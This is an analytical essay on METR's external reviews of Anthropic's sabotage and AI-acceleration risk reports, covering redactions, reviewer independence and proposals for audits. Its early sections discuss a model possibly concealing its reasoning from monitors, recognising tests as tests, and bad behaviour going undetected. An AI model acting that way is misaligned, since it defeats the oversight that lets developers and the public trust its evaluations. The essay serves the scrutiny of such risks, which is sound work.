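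For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers read the unredacted report, a draft critique by another team at Anthropic, and data samples from the company's tests of the model's behaviour. They gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. They also asked how it had checked the accuracy of its monitoring, how much training might have affected the model's written reasoning, and whether any employee had blown the whistle. METR published the checklist but couldn't publish the answers.

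METR rated 16 claims on three criteria: whether Anthropic had given enough information, whether its reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It reserved the rating "critical" for problems severe enough to make it reject the report's main conclusion, and found none. It agreed with 14 claims and mostly agreed with the other two.

METR and Anthropic disagreed mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 couldn't conceal its thinking on complex tasks. METR replied that a model might not need to write anything down to act on a simple bad aim or to notice that someone was testing it. Monitoring the model's written reasoning would then miss some of what it is meant to catch. METR still thought this unlikely in Opus 4 and agreed that the sabotage risk was low.

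Anthropic made many changes in response to an earlier draft of the review, which listed 23 problems, six of them significant. The published review lists 12, three of them significant. Some of those 12 are new, so more than half of the original problems are no longer listed.

METR also judged the redactions. It asked what Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were good, whether Anthropic had balanced secrecy and transparency reasonably, and whether any missing material affected METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small, Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, and METR considered them justified. The only ones that mattered to METR's conclusions concerned how much Opus 4 and 4.1 differed from earlier models. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic told readers that it had shared an estimate of the increase in computing power behind Opus 4, but didn't publish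 the estimate.

METR (2026) reviewed two unredacted versions of Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6, dated 11 February and 3 March 2026. It explained how its two reviews differed, so readers could see how the argument changed, which a single review of the final text would not have shown. METR expected Anthropic to bring the public report into line with the March version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence in that version generally clear, with some places where more analysis would help. According to an AI-written summary on PulseAugur, the two main disagreements were that Opus 4.6 might have recognised some tests as tests, which would weaken their results, and that some bad behaviour might have gone undetected.

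### A conclusion with too little support

METR's May 2026 review was harsher. In its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research in any field. METR agreed that the risk was very low but found that Anthropic's evidence didn't adequately support the claim. METR could reach both judgments because it used the pilot's criteria, which rate how good an argument is separately from whether its conclusion is true.

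Much of the evidence was private. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability, its monitoring for signs of faster progress, and a survey of how its staff used the model. METR had seen some of this material during other work with Anthropic. Anthropic didn't ask METR to comment on specific redactions, and METR didn't assess whether the company was right to leave the private evidence out.

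METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because few people answered. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no. In a hypothetical survey, 14 of 15 researchers say that a model couldn't replace a junior colleague, and the other leaves the question blank. If the 14 are a random sample, up to 19% of all researchers could disagree with them (the one-sided 95% limit). Counting the blank as a no lowers this limit only to 18%, but if the missing answer would have been yes, the limit is 28%. Anthropic's miscount was an error rather than an analysis choice, but it was probably a minor problem compared with the small sample.

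METR also found the survey questions too coarse. If a survey asks only whether a model can replace a researcher, people who now work twice as fast and people who have barely benefited will both answer no. METR similarly objected that Anthropic's wider argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research well before it could do all of it.

The survey's framing was also a problem. Asking whether a model could "do most of a colleague's work with some supervision" would probably get more yeses than the similar-sounding question of whether it could "replace a colleague". METR also pointed to its own research on how badly people judge their gains from AI. It recommended a larger survey with different framing and finer answer options, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

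Based only on what Anthropic presented, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field. This later evidence is a good reason to think the model was safe in this respect, but it doesn't justify the original decision, because Anthropic couldn't have had it in February.

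METR published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for changes Anthropic was expected to make, and advised people to read the original. This prevents a company's later corrections from making its first argument look better than it was.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August included an updated threshold for automated AI research. It also addressed the possibility that AI might speed up research without taking it over, which METR had found missing in May. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed AI had made its research significantly faster, but didn't yet believe the research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

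A factor of two matters because Anthropic's scaling policy uses it to define dramatic acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, explains that Anthropic planned to have stronger protection against theft and closer monitoring of its internal AI development in place by the time it reached that point. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones.)

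Anthropic's private version of the report was less definite than the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version said AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

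Anthropic has a reasonable defence. The 1.97 figure is below two, it came from one indicator among several, and the company gave a reason for thinking its central estimate was too high. The public sentence was also about AI's effect, while an indicator of overall progress would include other causes, so the two may not be comparable. In a twofold acceleration, AI's own contribution may be a factor of only about 1.7, as Lifland and colleagues estimated for October.

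The public sentence sounded too certain. If 1.97 was about as uncertain as METR's later estimate of 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8), there was roughly a 46% chance that the true figure was above two. If Anthropic was right that its estimate was too high, and the error was 10%, the chance would still be about 22%. Readers of the public version would not have known that the company considered a figure above two plausible.

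Anthropic also seems unlikely to have announced that it had doubled its speed if the same indicator had come out at 2.03. Two estimates that close deserve almost the same description, and "probably a little under two, but possibly over" would have fitted either. Confidentiality doesn't explain why Anthropic left this wording out, because it would have revealed nothing about how the company does its research.

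METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. In its review of the section on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which is close to what the company had written privately.

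So the estimate was defensible, but the summary was misleading about its uncertainty. The missing caveat favoured the company by making the threshold look further away, but that isn't enough to establish distortion. If Anthropic had been trying to hide the caveat, it probably wouldn't have given METR the private version, or let METR publish the discrepancy when it could have redacted any non-public information.

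The correction was also slow. Zvi notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July. METR's review came out on 5 November, 12 weeks after Benzinga's article and nearly four months after that cutoff. At double the old pace, that gap would contain almost eight months of progress. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock-market listing that it has crossed the line, citing both the current pace and what it expects from its next models.

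### What Anthropic removed in November

METR published its review alongside its wider assessment of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated, and the same redaction terms applied to both. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether METR's findings depended significantly on what was removed.

Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's summary of the data it saw, which included benchmark scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains them, computing power by area of work, staff numbers, and records of which people had contributed to progress. METR also held about 15 interviews on topics agreed in advance, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Anthropic refused a small number of requests. Brinsa reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to the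 unreleased models.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions, the benchmark trend, some comments from staff and a general list of the data it had used. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might stop progress from accelerating further. METR added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

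Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement carried by ETV Bharat that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and called this a trade-off the company was still weighing.

The second reason is the better one. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up AI research, publishing the most effective methods could make the problem worse. But this is a stronger reason to withhold the methods than to withhold the size of their effects. A rival couldn't learn how to speed up its own experiments from a figure for how much faster another company's have become, though a list of such figures might help it work out where to look. It is also hard for outsiders to separate the two reasons, because details that would help competitors are nearly always commercially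 sensitive too.

In 2025, METR reviewed whether the redactions were reasonable and confirmed that they were. In November 2026, by Brinsa's account, METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it. It also acknowledged that readers now have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

That reliance is greatest where analysts are most likely to differ. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. A sceptic could try each interpretation on public data and see how much the answer changed, but outsiders cannot do this with redacted evidence.

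Withheld evidence also makes a conclusion harder to refute. The philosopher Toby Ord argued that the benchmark scores fit a smaller acceleration, of about 1.4 times, if a one-off jump explains part of the rise. Rodriguez quotes the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, who replied that the scores weren't METR's main reason for its conclusion, but were the only part of its analysis that Anthropic hadn't redacted. She adds that the redacted evidence made METR take its estimate more seriously. Both points may be true, but Ord can't see the evidence he would need to rebut.

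### Terms that any company could walk away from

Earlier in the year, METR had used a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning, and to private information about how they used and monitored those models. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

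These terms were weaker than November's in two respects. Any company could leave without public notice at any time before it approved the release of its information. If a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn because it disliked what METR was finding, nobody outside would know. Chatbot Arena has the same selection problem, but here a whole company would be missing from the results.

METR also flagged only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admitted that this was a subjective call and that some interesting supporting details were removed without a note. But it reported that no unflagged redaction was important to its conclusions. In November the gaps were much larger, but readers knew that most of the key evidence was missing.

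The table compares these terms with those of two other arrangements from October 2026. One was *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a light review of a different part of the August report. The other gives METR staff a long-term place inside Anthropic.

| Arrangement | What METR could see | What a company could block | What happened |
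|---|---|---|---|
| Four companies, early 2026 | Internal models and private information | Its own non-public information, or its whole participation | METR flagged only highly relevant redactions |
| Review of misalignment section, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Any part of the review, or all of it | No redactions |
| Acceleration assessment, November 2026 | Internal data and about 15 interviews over 11 weeks | Any non-public information | Most of the key evidence removed |
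| Embedded staff, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk teams see | Narrowly defined information | Too early to judge |

Anthropic removed nothing from the October review, over which it had the most power, but removed most of the important evidence from the November review, where its rights were narrower. This is probably because the October reviewers had seen only the risk report and had little confidential information to reveal. A short list of redactions can therefore mean that a company was open with the public or that it told the reviewer very little, so readers need to know what the reviewer saw before they find the lack of redactions reassuring.

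### Reviewers who need to be invited back

METR depends on companies for access, but its *Featured Research* page states that it takes no payment for its risk assessments. The page also states that companies have provided access and tokens (free use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used these tokens mostly for data analysis in the November work.

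In the Frontier Risk Report, METR is unusually frank about how this dependence affected its work. It offered companies the silent exit partly to preserve good relations, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Dropping poorly supported claims is good practice, but the lack of comparisons is a loss to readers who want to know which developer is the most careful. METR stands by its conclusions despite these compromises.

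METR's record with Anthropic offers some reassurance. METR found the February report's argument inadequate, and Anthropic then gave it much more access. With that access, METR concluded that the company had understated its acceleration. A reviewer mainly concerned with staying on good terms would probably have softened both findings. But a company that disliked such criticism could choose someone else next time, and other reviewers will have noticed that.

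Anthropic and OpenAI also sought significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report. Anthropic later became more flexible.

### Stronger forms of review

Anthropic's new system has three stages of access. Evaluators at the first stage carry out narrow investigations and need the company's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, is reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August report on these terms. At the second stage, evaluators see more and can publish without permission, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. METR is the only evaluator at the third stage. Six of its staff have Anthropic laptops, office space and access to internal systems.

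Starting with limited access makes sense when a company doesn't yet know whether a reviewer can protect its secrets. But the company has the most control at this first stage, when reviewers have the least experience of dealing with it. If Anthropic blocked a critical review, the public might never learn that the review existed. Requiring the company to announce every review when it begins, and to disclose any refusal to allow publication, would fix this without revealing anything confidential.

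The terms for embedded staff look much better than November's. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without disclosing what it covers. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists three kinds of information Anthropic may remove: customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. If that list is complete, much of what Anthropic removed in November wouldn't qualify, since the list doesn't include measures of research speed or staff numbers. The first assessment under these terms will be a good test of whether the grounds for removal are as "narrowly defined" as they appear. McCandlish has stressed that the November work was separate and began earlier.

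Embedded reviewers could also have caught the August wording before publication, instead of 12 weeks later. But after months in the same office, they may come to see problems as their hosts do. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike a bank, however, Anthropic can pick its reviewers and decline to renew the arrangement.

A second team of reviewers would help most with the evidence that can be interpreted in several ways. METR's assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half people 11 weeks. A second team might need less time because it could use the data Anthropic had already collected. It should write down its conclusions before reading METR's, to avoid the imitation that Gao and Xiao found among their AI analysts.

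The August report includes a review of its misalignment section by Claude, Anthropic's own model. That review may catch mistakes, but it can't count as independent. Management shouldn't choose the second team either, because its own work is under review. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps govern Anthropic but doesn't run the business, would be more credible in that role. It has the power to request an outside review of the risk report, though Zvi notes that it hadn't done so for August's.

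A fixed analysis plan would have directly addressed the August problem. Before seeing the figures, Anthropic and METR could have agreed on the indicators, how to combine them and the public wording for each possible result. For example, they might have required the public report to say so if the plausible range included two. They could have published that rule without revealing any data. A plan can't cover every question that an assessment raises, but it could cover the main estimate and require METR to label later analyses as exploratory.

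None of these measures is binding. Six companies signed the White House agreement on independent evaluations, but it is voluntary. METR proposed in October that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly, and disclose redactions and limits on access, but it can't make them do so.

A law could require developers to give a qualified auditor access, bar them from withdrawing partway through the review, and require that the full report go to a regulator bound by confidentiality. The regulator could check the redactions without any competitor seeing the material, which would answer both of Anthropic's reasons for withholding it from an independent reader. Zvi, taking up a suggestion by Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena the full METR report. That would be quicker than passing a law, but it would settle only this case, and a politician who obtained the report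 might be less careful with it than a regulator.

Audits required by law have their own weaknesses. Few people outside the companies can judge this kind of evidence, and many of those who can have worked for a developer or hope to. If a statute lists specific tests, they may also be out of date by the time it takes effect. It would be better for the statute to specify the auditor's powers and let the auditor choose the tests. Those powers could include the right to see the private version of a risk report and to publish any difference from the public version that changes the report's meaning.
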